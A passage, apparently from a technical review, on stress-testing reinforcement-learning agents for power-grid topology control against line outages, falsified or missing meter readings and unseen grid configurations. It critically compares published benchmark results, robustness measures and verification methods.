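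Nine of the 24 weeks were not completed by any agent. Most of the nine were in winter, when demand was highest. Marot and colleagues examined them afterwards. Four looked solvable with topology changes alone, three would also have needed redispatch, and two looked nearly impossible without measures that the competition didn't allow, such as cutting off some customers. Such a review helps to separate an agent's mistakes from the limits of the grid, although it relies on expert judgement rather than proof.

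An agent's ability can be uneven, as one of the two nearly impossible weeks shows. At 6 a.m. on a December day, the opponent removed a very high-voltage line that supplied much of one region. Only Baidu's agent survived this outage, taking 20 actions in four hours, some in sequences too complex for human operators to analyse easily. It then failed after another outage that the organisers thought a person could probably have handled.

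### The effect of training with an opponent

Because the two competitions of 2020 differed mainly in the opponent, Omnes and colleagues could run the same agents under both sets of conditions:

| Agent | Opponent available in training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness track, first place | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Robustness track, second place | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
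| Robustness track, third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Leading agent from the earlier competition | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Baseline that only reconnects lines | Not trained | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Do-nothing baseline | Not trained | 0 | 0 |

The agent that trained without the opponent lost 39 points when it faced one. The top two agents lost 10 and 12, but the third-placed agent lost 29 despite training with the opponent. These results suggest that training with outages helps, but the table includes only one strong agent that trained without them, and that agent differed from the others in more than its training. Omnes and colleagues accept that they cannot draw a firm conclusion from this comparison.

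Doing nothing scores 0 in both competitions by definition (last row), even if the grid fails much sooner with an opponent. The fall in an agent's score therefore measures lost advantage over doing nothing, not lost survival time.

### RL2Grid

RL2Grid, released in 2025, turned the competition grids into a standard benchmark with 39 tasks. Staff of the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz co-wrote it. Users can add two hand-written rules, both shaped by operators' practice, to a learned agent. The idle rule is the do-nothing rule with the 95% threshold. The recovery rule returns the grid to its original topology, one substation at a time, during the quiet periods below that threshold.

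Marchesini and colleagues tested several standard learning algorithms. The best known is PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, which improves the agent in small steps by limiting how much each update can change its behaviour. The table gives average survival rates over a month:

| Grid | Outages | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule | Best of all methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
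| 14 substations | Maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations | Maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | Maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations with batteries | Maintenance and opponent | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.29 may not be due to surprise outages alone, because the 36-substation grid is also larger and offers far more possible actions. Of the two 118-substation grids, the one with an opponent has the higher best survival rate. An opponent is unlikely to make a grid easier to run, but that grid also has batteries, which can relieve lines, and the two grids differ in other ways, including their number of loads.

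A fair test of the opponent's effect would add or remove the opponent and change nothing else. RL2Grid includes a 36-substation grid that has maintenance but no opponent, with the same number of lines, generators and loads as the one in the table. Marchesini and colleagues did not include it in these experiments. The 0.99 for the 14-substation grid is also no evidence about surprise outages, because that grid has no opponent.

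The low figures come from general-purpose algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, and the topology agents in the table had only 50 actions to choose from, so the results don't show the limit of what learning can do. Competition teams, by contrast, spent months on agents built for one grid. Still, standard methods, even with operators' rules added, could not keep these larger grids running for more than about nine days of a month on average. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) have since extended the approach to cases where several agents share control.

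### Opponents trained against the agent

A random opponent may cause mostly harmless outages. A tester can search for damaging ones by training the opponent with reinforcement learning too, using a reward that rises as the agent's falls. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan and colleagues trained such an opponent against winning agents from the competitions. It could act on about a sixth of the lines every 50 steps, or nearly six times a day, in episodes of up to 864 steps, or three days.

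Baidu's agent from the robustness track survived all 864 steps when there were no outages. It survived an average of 104 steps when the opponent picked lines uniformly at random, and only 7 steps (35 minutes) against the trained opponent. The agent was prepared for one outage a day, so even the random test was much harsher than the competition it had won. An agent's results against an opponent are hard to interpret without knowing how often the opponent acts.

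The strength of a trained opponent depends on the agent it trained against. The winner of the earlier 2020 competition survived 790 steps when there were no outages, 444 against an opponent trained against a much weaker agent, and 18 against one trained against a copy of the winner. A tester who used only the opponent trained against the weaker agent would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the winner was to outages.

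Performance without outages can also be a poor guide to performance with them. Without outages, the winner survived 790 steps and another agent from the same competition survived 451. Against the opponent that had trained on the winner, however, the winner lasted only 18 steps, while the other agent lasted 98.

Pan and colleagues then used their opponents for training. They gave the earlier winner 100 rounds of ordinary training followed by 100 rounds with an opponent. All versions of the agent shared the same design, which makes this a better test of adversarial training than the comparison between competition entries. The figures are average steps survived, out of 864:

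| Opponent used in training | Test without outages | Test with uniform random outages | Test with weighted random outages | Test with trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Uniform random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the trained opponent helped in every test, including the one without outages. Training against random outages helped much less and gave no protection against the trained opponent. In the hardest test, the best version survived only 333 steps, or a little over a day.

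Two features of the experiment limit these results. Pan and colleagues first removed from the opponent's list any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout. This makes sense for training, because an agent learns nothing from an outage it can't survive, but under the N-1 rule those are the most important lines. They also kept the opponent fixed while the agent improved. A new opponent trained against the improved agent might find weaknesses the old one missed, so 333 steps is not a guaranteed minimum.

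The University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces* (2026) describes a simulated grid in which a challenger and the operating agent both keep learning. The challenger creates new problems as the operating agent learns to solve the old ones. It can also draw on the experience of grid companies, and in one case it learned from a street in Vienna where many residents charge their electric cars at the same time. Eric Veith, who leads the research group, considers field tests on a real grid hardly feasible at present, so the evidence still comes only from simulation.

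### Several outages at once

Storms can remove several lines together. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested an agent on such cases. It has two separately trained policies, one for ordinary conditions and one that takes over when any line passes a loading threshold. They raised the load on the 14-substation grid by 25%, removed every possible combination of one to five of its 20 lines at the start, and added an opponent that could act at every step and targeted heavily loaded lines. They counted the steps survived out of 100, a little over eight hours:

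| Lines removed at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 95.10 | 98.97 | 99.05 | 99.13 | 99.11 |
| Without an agent | 70.20 | 37.45 | 15.28 | 4.56 | 0.93 |

The gap between the rows is very large, but the first row's average of 99.11 steps is hard to reconcile with the grid's layout. The grid's 20 lines have 40 ends shared among 14 substations, so at least one substation has no more than two lines. Of the 15,504 ways to remove five lines, at least 816 (5.3%) cut that substation off completely. Grid2Op normally ends the episode when this happens, whatever the agent does next. If those cases counted as immediate failures, the average could not exceed 94.7 steps.

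The simulation must therefore have departed from the usual rules, perhaps by letting the agent reconnect lines before the failure took effect. The published rule for the opponent must also be incomplete, because read literally it disconnects every line on the grid whenever none is heavily loaded. The result may still show that the agent does far better than taking no action under the experiment's conditions, but it is not good evidence that a grid could lose any five lines and keep operating.

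*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tests an agent on three grids, each with a different outage model. The agent predicts how heavily each possible action would load the lines and considers only the most promising actions. On the 14-substation grid, for which the paper describes no opponent, it survived the full week of 2,017 steps. On the 36-substation grid, which included maintenance, it survived 1,774 steps (88%). The 118-substation grid added batteries and an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines per step, one in each of three areas. The agent survived 435 steps there (22%), compared with 113 for PPO and 718 for a specialised agent adapted from the winner of the 2023 competition.

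Grid size, batteries and outages change together here, as they do in RL2Grid, and each average comes from only five episodes. On the largest grid, the agent also made at most one change per step, although the rules allowed changes in all three areas and the opponent could act in three places at once. Dogoulis and Cordy believe that making so few changes explains part of the agent's deficit.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) also reports a high survival rate, but from a test without an opponent. The paper adapts AlphaZero, a program for board games that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. The agent survived 98.43% of a 28-day period on the 14-substation grid, against 10.5% for doing nothing. The experiment tested how well the agent handled ordinary congestion, not surprise outages.

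Zetto and colleagues also found that a list of 82 actions selected with an N-1 criterion gave worse results than a list of 203 selected without it. They attribute this to the shorter list leaving out actions the agent needed. Also, a test without surprise outages does not measure the security that an N-1 criterion is meant to provide.

### How many lines a random test misses

Suppose an opponent on the 36-substation grid can disconnect any of the 59 lines. It picks two a day, uniformly at random, for 28 days, which makes 56 outages. That may seem almost enough to test every line once, but random picks repeat. The chance that one pick misses a particular line is 58/59, so the chance that all 56 picks miss it is

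(58/59)^56 ≈ 0.38.

The expected number of untested lines is 59 × 0.38, or about 23. If the grid has exactly one line whose loss always causes a blackout, an agent has a 38% chance of completing the month without facing that outage. On the 118-substation grid, which has 186 lines, the same test would leave about 138 untested.

Running a longer test is a slow way to cover every line. At two random outages a day, hitting all 59 lines at least once takes 275 outages on average, or four and a half months. A 95% chance of hitting them all requires about 410 outages, or nearly seven months. A shuffled list of the 59 lines would cover every one in 30 days, and the agent still would not know the order.

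These figures assume that the agent survives to the end of the episode. A blackout in the first week ends the episode before the later outages happen, so the weakest agents face the fewest outages. Weighted picks usually reduce coverage further, because the opponent picks some lines more often than others.

In the 2020 competition, by contrast, an agent that completed all 24 weeks faced 168 outages on only ten lines, about 17 per line. This covered those ten lines very well, but the opponent never removed any of the other 49.

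The timing of an outage matters as well as the choice of line, since an outage that is harmless at 3 a.m. may overload the grid at 6 p.m. The random opponent tries 56 of the 475,776 possible outages in a 28-day test, which has 8,064 steps at which any of the 59 lines could fail.

### Exhaustive checks

Marchesini and colleagues recognise this weakness in their own benchmark. They argue that future simulations should replace random opponents with exhaustive N-1 checks, opponents tailored to the agent under test, or both.

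The simplest exhaustive check pauses the simulation at every step, removes each line in turn and calculates the resulting flows. For 59 lines over 28 days, this takes 475,776 calculations. That would be a lot to run in a control room within a few minutes, but the tester only has to run them once, and the agent doesn't have to wait for the results.

Omnes and colleagues ran this check on the competition agents for the ten lines on the opponent's list. Each line scored 1 if its loss would cause no overload and 0 if it would. They combined the scores into a weighted sum in which the worst 20% of lines carried 95% of the weight. If one line scores 0 and the rest score 1, the weighted sum falls about 78% below its maximum. A plain average would fall by 10%, and a strict worst-case measure would fall to zero.

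Baidu's agent had the best result in almost all 24 weeks. For each of the ten lines, losing the line was also less likely to cause an overload under Baidu's agent than under the baseline that only reconnects lines. The agents in second and third place did no better overall than the baseline, although they had beaten it by more than 30 points in the competition. Omnes and colleagues suggest that these agents relied on fixing overloads after an outage rather than preparing for one. The researchers' check could not detect this ability because it calculates the flows before the agent can respond.

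An experiment from the 2021 competition supports this explanation. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple program that warned the operator of an approaching blackout, then added a simulation of the loss of each line on the opponent's list. With an agent that did nothing, the addition raised the number of successful warnings from 14 to 21 in 24 scenarios. With an agent that took corrective actions, the number rose only from 10 to 13. A predicted overload is a much less reliable sign of failure when the agent may be able to remove it than when nobody will act on it.

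A second kind of exhaustive check lets the agent respond. The tester saves the state of the grid, removes one line for four hours, lets the agent act, and records whether the grid survives. The tester then restores the saved state and repeats the test with the next line. The saved state has to come from the agent's own run, because the agent's earlier switching determines how well the grid can withstand an outage. With 59 lines and a start at every hour of one day, this takes 1,416 runs of 48 steps, or about as much simulation as eight ordinary 28-day episodes. This gives a separate loss for every line and hour, which a worst-case definition of robustness requires.

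A tester needs both checks. An agent that passes only the second depends on acting correctly within minutes of every outage, so a delay or a rejected recommendation could still lead to a blackout.

Testing every case becomes impractical when outages follow one another. With 59 lines and one outage a day, a single week has 59^7, or about 2.5 trillion, possible sequences, even if the time of each outage is fixed. A trained opponent can search for damaging sequences without trying them all. Any sequence it finds gives the tester a definite weakness to examine. If it finds none, the agent may be robust, or the opponent may have been too weak. The earlier winner, for example, lasted 444 steps against one opponent but only 18 against a stronger one.

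## Testing against missing, wrong and manipulated measurements

An input perturbation leaves the grid unchanged but gives the agent wrong or missing data about it. This differs from a line outage, where the grid changes and the agent receives correct data about the change. A meter may break, a message may fail to arrive, or an attacker may alter readings on their way to the control room. These perturbations harm customers only if the agent responds badly to them.

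### How false data causes damage

Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 104, but its meter reads 10% low, so the agent receives a value of 93.6. If the agent acts only above the usual 95% threshold, it does nothing, and under Grid2Op's default rules the line soon trips. If the meter instead reads 10% high, a true flow of 87 megawatts appears as 95.7, and the agent starts switching operations that the grid didn't need.

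In this test, the whole loss of performance comes from the false data and the agent's response to it. The grid itself is unchanged, so the same agent would have lost nothing with correct data. After an outage, however, even the best controller may do worse, because the grid can carry less power.

Unlike an outage, false data can't bring down a grid on which nobody acts, because doing nothing requires no data. If an agent given false data keeps the grid running for less time than this do-nothing baseline, the operator would have been better off switching the agent off.

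### Three sources of false data

Tjhay and colleagues' framework comes from AI4REALNET, the EU project behind the position paper by Mussi and colleagues. The project's page on CORDIS, an EU research database, is titled *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* and lists the framework as a 2025 conference paper. The framework places a program between the simulator and the agent. The simulator calculates the true state of the grid, the program alters some of the values, and the agent chooses an action based on the altered values. The simulator then applies that action to the true state of the grid. Tjhay and colleagues use three such programs.

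One way to test an agent is to inject random faults, which represent ordinary failures of meters and communications. The tester sets the probability of a fault. Because the faults are generated without regard to the agent, they seldom affect an important reading just when the agent needs it.

Another test simulates an attacker who can observe how the agent reacts and wants to stay unnoticed. It makes small changes to the measurements, choosing them based on the agent's responses. The strength of the attack depends on how large the changes may be and how well the test predicts which ones will mislead the agent.

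The last is a learned adversary, a program that trains against the agent. It represents an attacker with time to practise, and may make small changes to a value or replace it with zero or a very large number. Its training limits its strength, as it does for a trained opponent that disconnects lines.

### Six measures of robustness

The table lists the study's robustness measures in simplified notation. The correct observation at step t is o_t, the altered one is õ_t, and π(o) is the action the agent chooses from observation o. With correct data, the agent earns a total reward R, survives T steps and takes N actions. R̃, T̃ and Ñ are the same quantities with altered data.

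| Measure | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reward | Fall in total reward, as a share of the normal total | (R − R̃) / R |
| Changed actions | Share of steps at which the false data changes the agent's choice | (1/T̃) · Σ 1[π(õ_t) ≠ π(o_t)] |
| Similarity of actions | Average closeness s of the two choices | (1/T̃) · Σ s(π(õ_t), π(o_t)) |
| Steps survived | Survival compared with normal | T̃ / T |
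| Reward per action | Average reward that each action earns | R̃ / Ñ, compared with R / N |
| Vulnerable inputs | How often the agent's choice changes when input i is false | c_i / n_i |

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the last row, n_i is the number of steps at which input i was false, and c_i is the number of those steps at which the agent changed its choice.

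To count changed actions, the tester has to query the agent twice at every step, once with the correct data and once with the altered data, while the grid is in the same true state. Comparing two separate runs would not work, because the states of the two grids diverge after one different action, and later differences in the agent's actions may be sensible responses to different conditions.

The similarity score distinguishes a slight change in the agent's action from a completely different action. A simple version is the share of switching operations that the two actions have in common. If one action moves three lines to another busbar and the other moves the same three lines plus one more, the score is 3/4.

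The score for vulnerable inputs shows a developer which readings most need a second meter or a stricter check. It is reliable only if the tester alters few inputs at a time. If the tester falsifies twenty values at once, the score rates a harmless input as just as vulnerable as the one that misled the agent.

The study also measures how quickly performance recovers, but it sets no threshold for an acceptable result on any measure.

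### Results on the 14-substation grid

The test covered 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days, on the 14-substation grid. The agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time under random faults and small, deliberately chosen changes, except when the probability of random faults was set to 100%. With the learned adversary, both reward and survival time fell below 30% of normal.

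If the agent normally completes every episode, 30% is less than eight and a half days. In Zetto and colleagues' test on a grid of the same size, an agent that did nothing lasted 10.5% of a 28-day period. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may differ in other settings, but the attacked agent may have been little better than no agent. Running a do-nothing agent on the same 35 episodes would show whether it was.

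The small chosen changes altered only 1.7 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, or about 14 in a full episode. This figure alone doesn't show whether the agent was hard to mislead or the program was poor at misleading it, so the good result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.

Earlier experiments found that small changes can do much more. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, constructed changes to minimise an agent's performance on the 14-substation and 118-substation grids, and performance fell significantly. In the same year, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, tested a topology agent from the Learning to Run a Power Network setting with changes of up to 5%. These are averages over 200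 test samples:

| | Correct data | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 202.4 | 168.8 | 42.1 |
| Steps survived | 17.9 | 14.4 | 4.9 |

Random changes to the data lowered the reward by 17%, while changes of the same size chosen to mislead the agent lowered it by 79%. But the agent survived only about 18 steps even with correct data, and the results varied widely between samples. Its estimates for its best few actions were also so close that a slight change in the data was enough to reorder them. A stronger agent may be harder to mislead, which could explain the difference from the 2025 result.

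A tester can increase the size of the changes to the measurements until the agent fails, and report its performance at each size. If the agent's actions hardly change even when the false data is extreme, the method used to generate the false data is probably too weak.

Chen and colleagues also compared learned agents for voltage control with a conventional controller that calculates its actions from a simplified model of the grid. They used a standard 39-bus grid (a bus is a junction where equipment connects). With correct data, the conventional controller and one of the learned agents performed almost equally, with average rewards of −1.41 and −1.42. Deliberate changes to the data lowered the conventional controller's average to −2.44 and the agent's to −8.21, a difference that testing only on correct data would not have revealed.

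### Weaknesses of the measures

An agent that never acts scores perfectly on changed actions and similarity, and loses no reward or survival time relative to its own normal result, because false data cannot affect it. Reporting the percentages together with the actual survival rate and the do-nothing baseline exposes such an agent.

Agents that act rarely get a smaller version of the same advantage. Suppose an agent acts in only 100 of the 8,064 steps. If false data changes 14 of those 100 decisions, the rate of changed decisions over all steps is only 1.7 per 1,000. A more informative rate divides by the number of steps at which the agent would have acted given either the correct or the altered data.

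Counting changed actions also treats a harmless change and a disastrous one alike. In a simulator, the tester can save the grid's state whenever the two choices differ, try both from that state, and record

h_t = ρ(π(õ_t)) − ρ(π(o_t))

where ρ is the highest line loading after the action. A value near zero means the new action was about as good as the original, and a large positive value means the false data led to a more heavily loaded line. For 14 changed actions, this takes only 28 extra simulations. It measures the immediate effect, so the tester may want to continue both runs for an hour to catch delayed harm.

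Reward per action can even rise when an agent fails, because an early blackout can end the episode before its harder steps. Under one of the three sources in the 2025 study, it rose by more than 20%. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for 2,000 easy steps and 0.7 points per step for the other 6,064, an average of 0.77 over the full episode. If false data causes a blackout at step 2,000, the average rises by 29% to 1.0, although the total reward falls by 68%.

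Total reward has a different problem, which is that it is not a physical quantity. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked an agent that controls voltage on a 123-bus distribution network, the lower-voltage part of the grid that delivers power to customers. They used a crude method of choosing false voltage readings and a more refined one, and counted every case in which a bus was more than 5% away from its nominal voltage over 1,200 hourly steps:

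| False data | Average reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Crude attack | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Refined attack | −19.96 | 5,437 |

The refined attack reduced the agent's reward less but caused 81% more violations. The reward also includes power losses and the cost of switching equipment, so ranking attacks by lost reward can put them in the wrong order for an operator whose main concern is safe voltages. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, an undated US national laboratory study of a small self-contained grid, reports frequency and voltage deviations as well as lost reward. For agents that relieve overloaded lines, the equivalent physical measures are how long lines stay above their limits and the energy not supplied to customers.

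### The 10% limit on false readings

The framework limits small changes to 10% of the true value. Tjhay and colleagues take this figure from Zheng and colleagues. It is based on an assumption about how large an error can be before state estimation detects it.

State estimation allows for the accuracy of each meter instead of using a fixed percentage. If a meter's standard error is 1%, a single reading that is 10% wrong is ten standard errors from the truth and would normally stand out. Several false readings that are consistent with one another are much harder to detect, whatever their size. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, also warns that deliberate false data can evade conventional detection.

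The limit may therefore be too generous for one faulty meter and too strict for a coordinated attack. A more realistic test would pass the altered readings through the operator's state estimation software and give the agent the output. The tester would have to add this stage to Grid2Op.

The limit also does not cover everything the learned adversary does. A simple plausibility check would reject a load reading a thousand times too high. The fall below 30% therefore applies to an agent without such a check. Repeating the test with one would show how much of the damage the check prevents.

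Setting readings to zero can be a realistic test, because some software fills gaps in the data with zeros. If a town's demand reading is missing, it then looks to the agent as if the town has suddenly stopped using electricity. A test of missing data should fill gaps the way the real system does, whether with zeros, the last reading or an estimate.

### Ordinary noise and a wrong grid model

Deliberate attacks are rare, but meters always have small errors. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the layout of a real low-voltage grid in northern Germany, with simulated future demand. The agent reduces solar output, car charging and heat-pump use when the grid is under strain. It receives readings from only 10% of the connection points, and a separate classifier first checks whether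 there is a problem to solve.

In the experiment, the agent reduced the total size of voltage and loading violations, compared with no action, by 98.9% with accurate readings and by 98.8% with noise based on the manufacturer's stated meter accuracy.

Training on an inaccurate model of the grid hurt performance far more than noisy readings did. Hoppe and colleagues trained another agent on a version of the grid in which the electrical properties of each line were off by a random amount, typically about 5%, then tested it on the original grid. The reduction in violations fell to 79.6%, and the number of cases with a remaining violation rose from 60 to 301, out of the 726 that had one when no action was taken. The classifier missed 9.2% of the problems, compared with 0.3% with the accurate model and 1.2% with noisy readings.

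An error in the grid model can push every decision in the same direction, whereas random noise changes from one reading to the next and its errors partly cancel. Here, the model error made the agent curtail too little. The experiment involved a different task on a much smaller kind of grid, but many transmission agents also rely on a grid model to simulate candidate actions. Accurate meters would not protect them from errors in that model, but testing them with slightly wrong line data would be easy.

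Filtering can reduce noise in measurements before they reach the agent. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, filtered noisy load data on a simplified transmission grid. They trained their agents, stopped further learning, and ran them on the same scenarios with noisy, filtered and true load data. Only the data differed between runs, so any difference in performance came from the data. Filtering reduced the error in the load data and improved control.

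This three-way comparison also shows how much of the damage a filter repairs:

(J_corrected − J_uncorrected) / (J_true − J_uncorrected)

If the survival rate is 70% with uncorrected data, 85% with corrected data and 90% with true data, the filter recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points lost, or 75%.

### Detecting false data

Another defence is to look for implausible jumps. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control*, Wan and colleagues (2022) correct an agent's observations according to how far each state is from the previous one. This makes sense because demand seldom changes sharply within minutes. But flows also jump when a line fails, so such a filter could hide a real outage from the agent. A tester should therefore repeat the line-outage tests with the filter on.

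In Zhang's method, several neural networks each predict the future reward of the agent's chosen action. Their predictions tend to be similar in situations that resemble their training and to differ in unfamiliar ones, so the difference between them serves as a measure of the agent's uncertainty. When it exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimisation program takes over from the agent.

To set the threshold, Zhang collects situations in which the agent did much worse than a reference controller and records the disagreement in each. If the tolerated share of missed cases is 5%, the threshold is the value that the disagreement exceeds in 95% of these situations. The 5% holds only for situations like those collected, which involved unusual demand, solar output and prices, not false readings.

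On a simulated distribution network, the best version gave an unfamiliar day a higher score than an ordinary day 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a standard statistical method that measures how unusual the data looks. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar days, the two methods raised false alarms on 5.8% and 5.9% of ordinary days, or about 21 days a year each. These figures combine false readings with unusual weather and demand, so they don't show how well either method detects manipulation.

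The advantage of Zhang's method is that it better judges which unfamiliar days are harmful. Its score had a correlation of 0.61 with the reward lost, while the simple methods had slightly negative correlations. An operator could use a simple method to detect unusual conditions, but would learn little about whether the agent can cope with them.

An attacker who knows about a detector may choose false data that the detector will miss. Zhang's experiment does not cover this case, because its simulated attackers tried to lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted cost, not to keep the disagreement low. The fallback optimisation program also needs a trustworthy source of data. If it receives the same false readings as the agent, it may also choose a wrong action.

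### Training with false data

Adversarial training, which helped agents to survive line outages in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, can also prepare them for false data. Chung and Zhang trained one new agent with the crude attack and another with the refined one, then tested both against each attack:

| Attack used in training | Reward with correct data | Violations, crude attack | Violations, refined attack |
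|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Crude | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| Refined | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Training with the refined attack protected one agent from both attacks, while training with the crude attack left the other somewhat vulnerable to the refined one. Neither agent performed worse on correct data as a result. Chung and Zhang suggest that the false data made the agents explore a wider range of situations during training.

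The zeros in the last row come from tests on three daily demand patterns, with voltage readings falsified by up to 0.1, the same maximum as in training. If 0.1 is a fraction of the nominal voltage, the test is demanding, because that is twice the deviation that counts as a violation. But it does not show how the agents would respond to missing readings or to false data about anything other than voltage.

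### Formal verification

Tests with false data cover only a sample of the possible inputs, while formal verification is an attempt to prove that a statement holds for every input in a given range.

Some proofs need only arithmetic. Suppose every reading is within 10% of the true line loading, and the agent acts once a reading passes 95%. It is certain to act only when the true loading exceeds 0.95/0.9, or 105.6%, so it may stay idle while a line is overloaded. To guarantee that it acts before any line passes its limit, the developer has to lower the threshold to 90%. If readings are within 2%, the usual 95% threshold is low enough, because the agent acts by the time the true loading reaches 96.9%.

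Proving anything about a neural network's choices takes specialised software, because those choices do not follow from a single threshold. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the verification methods into those that check one decision and those that check a sequence of decisions.

For a single decision, the developer specifies a range of inputs X and a set of unsafe actions Y, and the software tries to prove that no input in X leads to an action in Y. For example, X could contain every observation within 2% of a recorded one, and Y could contain the action that disconnects a particular line. Whether that action is unsafe depends on the state of the grid, so the developer has to define Y separately for each X.

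An exact method gives either a proof or a counterexample, which is a specific observation that leads to the unsafe action. The developer can add the counterexample to the training data. But in the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the agent's neural network.

Faster methods calculate outer limits on the network's output. If the limits exclude every unsafe action, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the result may be inconclusive, because the limits can be wider than the actual range of outputs. Suppose a network calculates x − x for some x between 0.8 and 0.9. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated can only place it between −0.1 and 0.1. Dividing the input range into smaller pieces narrows the limits but requires more calculations.

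The survey's comparison of tools shows how much faster inexact methods can be. One exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while a probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds to find about 90% of them, with an error of 0.06%. The other tasks include balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft, but none involves a power grid. The pole-balancing agent receives four numbers, whereas describing just the topology of the 14-substation grid takes 57.

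Even proving that an agent is robust at each step would not guarantee that the grid survives an episode. Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can still accumulate until the agent reaches an unsafe state. Proving safety over many steps requires a model of how the grid responds to each action, and the number of possible states grows quickly. If the agent also uses hand-written rules or simulates candidate actions, the proof has to cover those as well as the neural network.

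Proofs that account for grid physics exist for a simpler problem, in which a neural network calculates generator settings in one step. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) gives upper limits on how badly those settings could violate the grid's constraints over a whole range of inputs. Exact calculations are practical only for networks of moderate size, and the nonlinear power flow equations often make them intractable. The results don't carry over directly to an agent that acts every five minutes for a month, because these networks don't make a sequence of decisions.

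*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) does cover sequences, and calculates a guaranteed minimum for a score based on an agent's total reward when false data stays within a set limit. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed minimums, especially when the limit on false data was large. The experiments used standard learning tasks and a machine-replacement problem, not grids. For a grid agent, the guarantee's usefulness would also depend on how well the reward reflects grid performance. In Chung and Zhang's experiment, the attack that reduced the reward less caused more voltage violations.

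## Testing on grid configurations absent from training

An agent can receive correct data and still fail because the grid's layout is new to it. Engineers take lines out for repair, split substations in new ways and build new equipment, and no training set covers every layout that results. An unseen configuration is a topology or set of outages absent from the agent's training data. Almost any test on a large grid involves one, so saying that an agent was tested on unseen configurations means little without describing how much they differed from those in training.

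### Degrees of novelty

| What is new | Example | Can a network with a fixed set of inputs run? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and generation | A colder January on the usual topology | Yes |
| A single outage | Line 3 is out, but only other lines failed in training | Yes |
| A combination of changes | Two lines are out and a substation is split, but training had only one change at a time | Yes |
| Added equipment | A new line or wind farm | Only with spare inputs |
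| The whole grid | Training on 14 substations, testing on 118 | No |

The hidden weeks of the 2020 competition mainly tested agents on new demand and generation, since the random opponent always chose from the same ten lines.

A developer can train on every single-line outage but not on every combination of outages. The 14-substation grid has 190 pairs of lines, and the 118-substation grid has 17,205. A common test is therefore to train with at most one change and test with two. *LEAP nets for power grid perturbations* (2019) compared single and double changes on a simulated 118-substation grid. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) and *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2025) both use test sets with two lines out at once. All three papers concern models that predict power flows, so they show how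 to build such a test but not how an agent would perform on it.

Busbar splits make it too easy to claim that a test configuration is new. The 14-substation grid has 1.4 billion topologies, so one picked at random is almost certainly absent from a training set of 200,000 examples, but it may differ from one of those examples only in which busbar a single load is connected to. A tester can report the distance to the nearest training configuration, counted as the number of lines whose status differs plus the number of elements on a different busbar.

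Added equipment is easy to imitate without designing a new grid. The tester removes a line throughout training and restores it for the test.

### How test data leaks into training

The most common mistake is to split the data at random by time step. A grid changes little in five minutes, so neighbouring steps are nearly identical. If 80% of the steps go to training, the chance that a test step has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. A neural network can then score well by memorising that neighbour.

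Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, measured this effect in models that predict how many customers lose power in bad weather. With a random split and standard weather data, the average error was about 1,800 customers per county per day. When they held out whole events, the error rose by more than 50%, to about 2,770, and no model did meaningfully better than a baseline that predicted the same average for every county. That baseline is strict because it uses the true average of the test data, which no forecaster would have.

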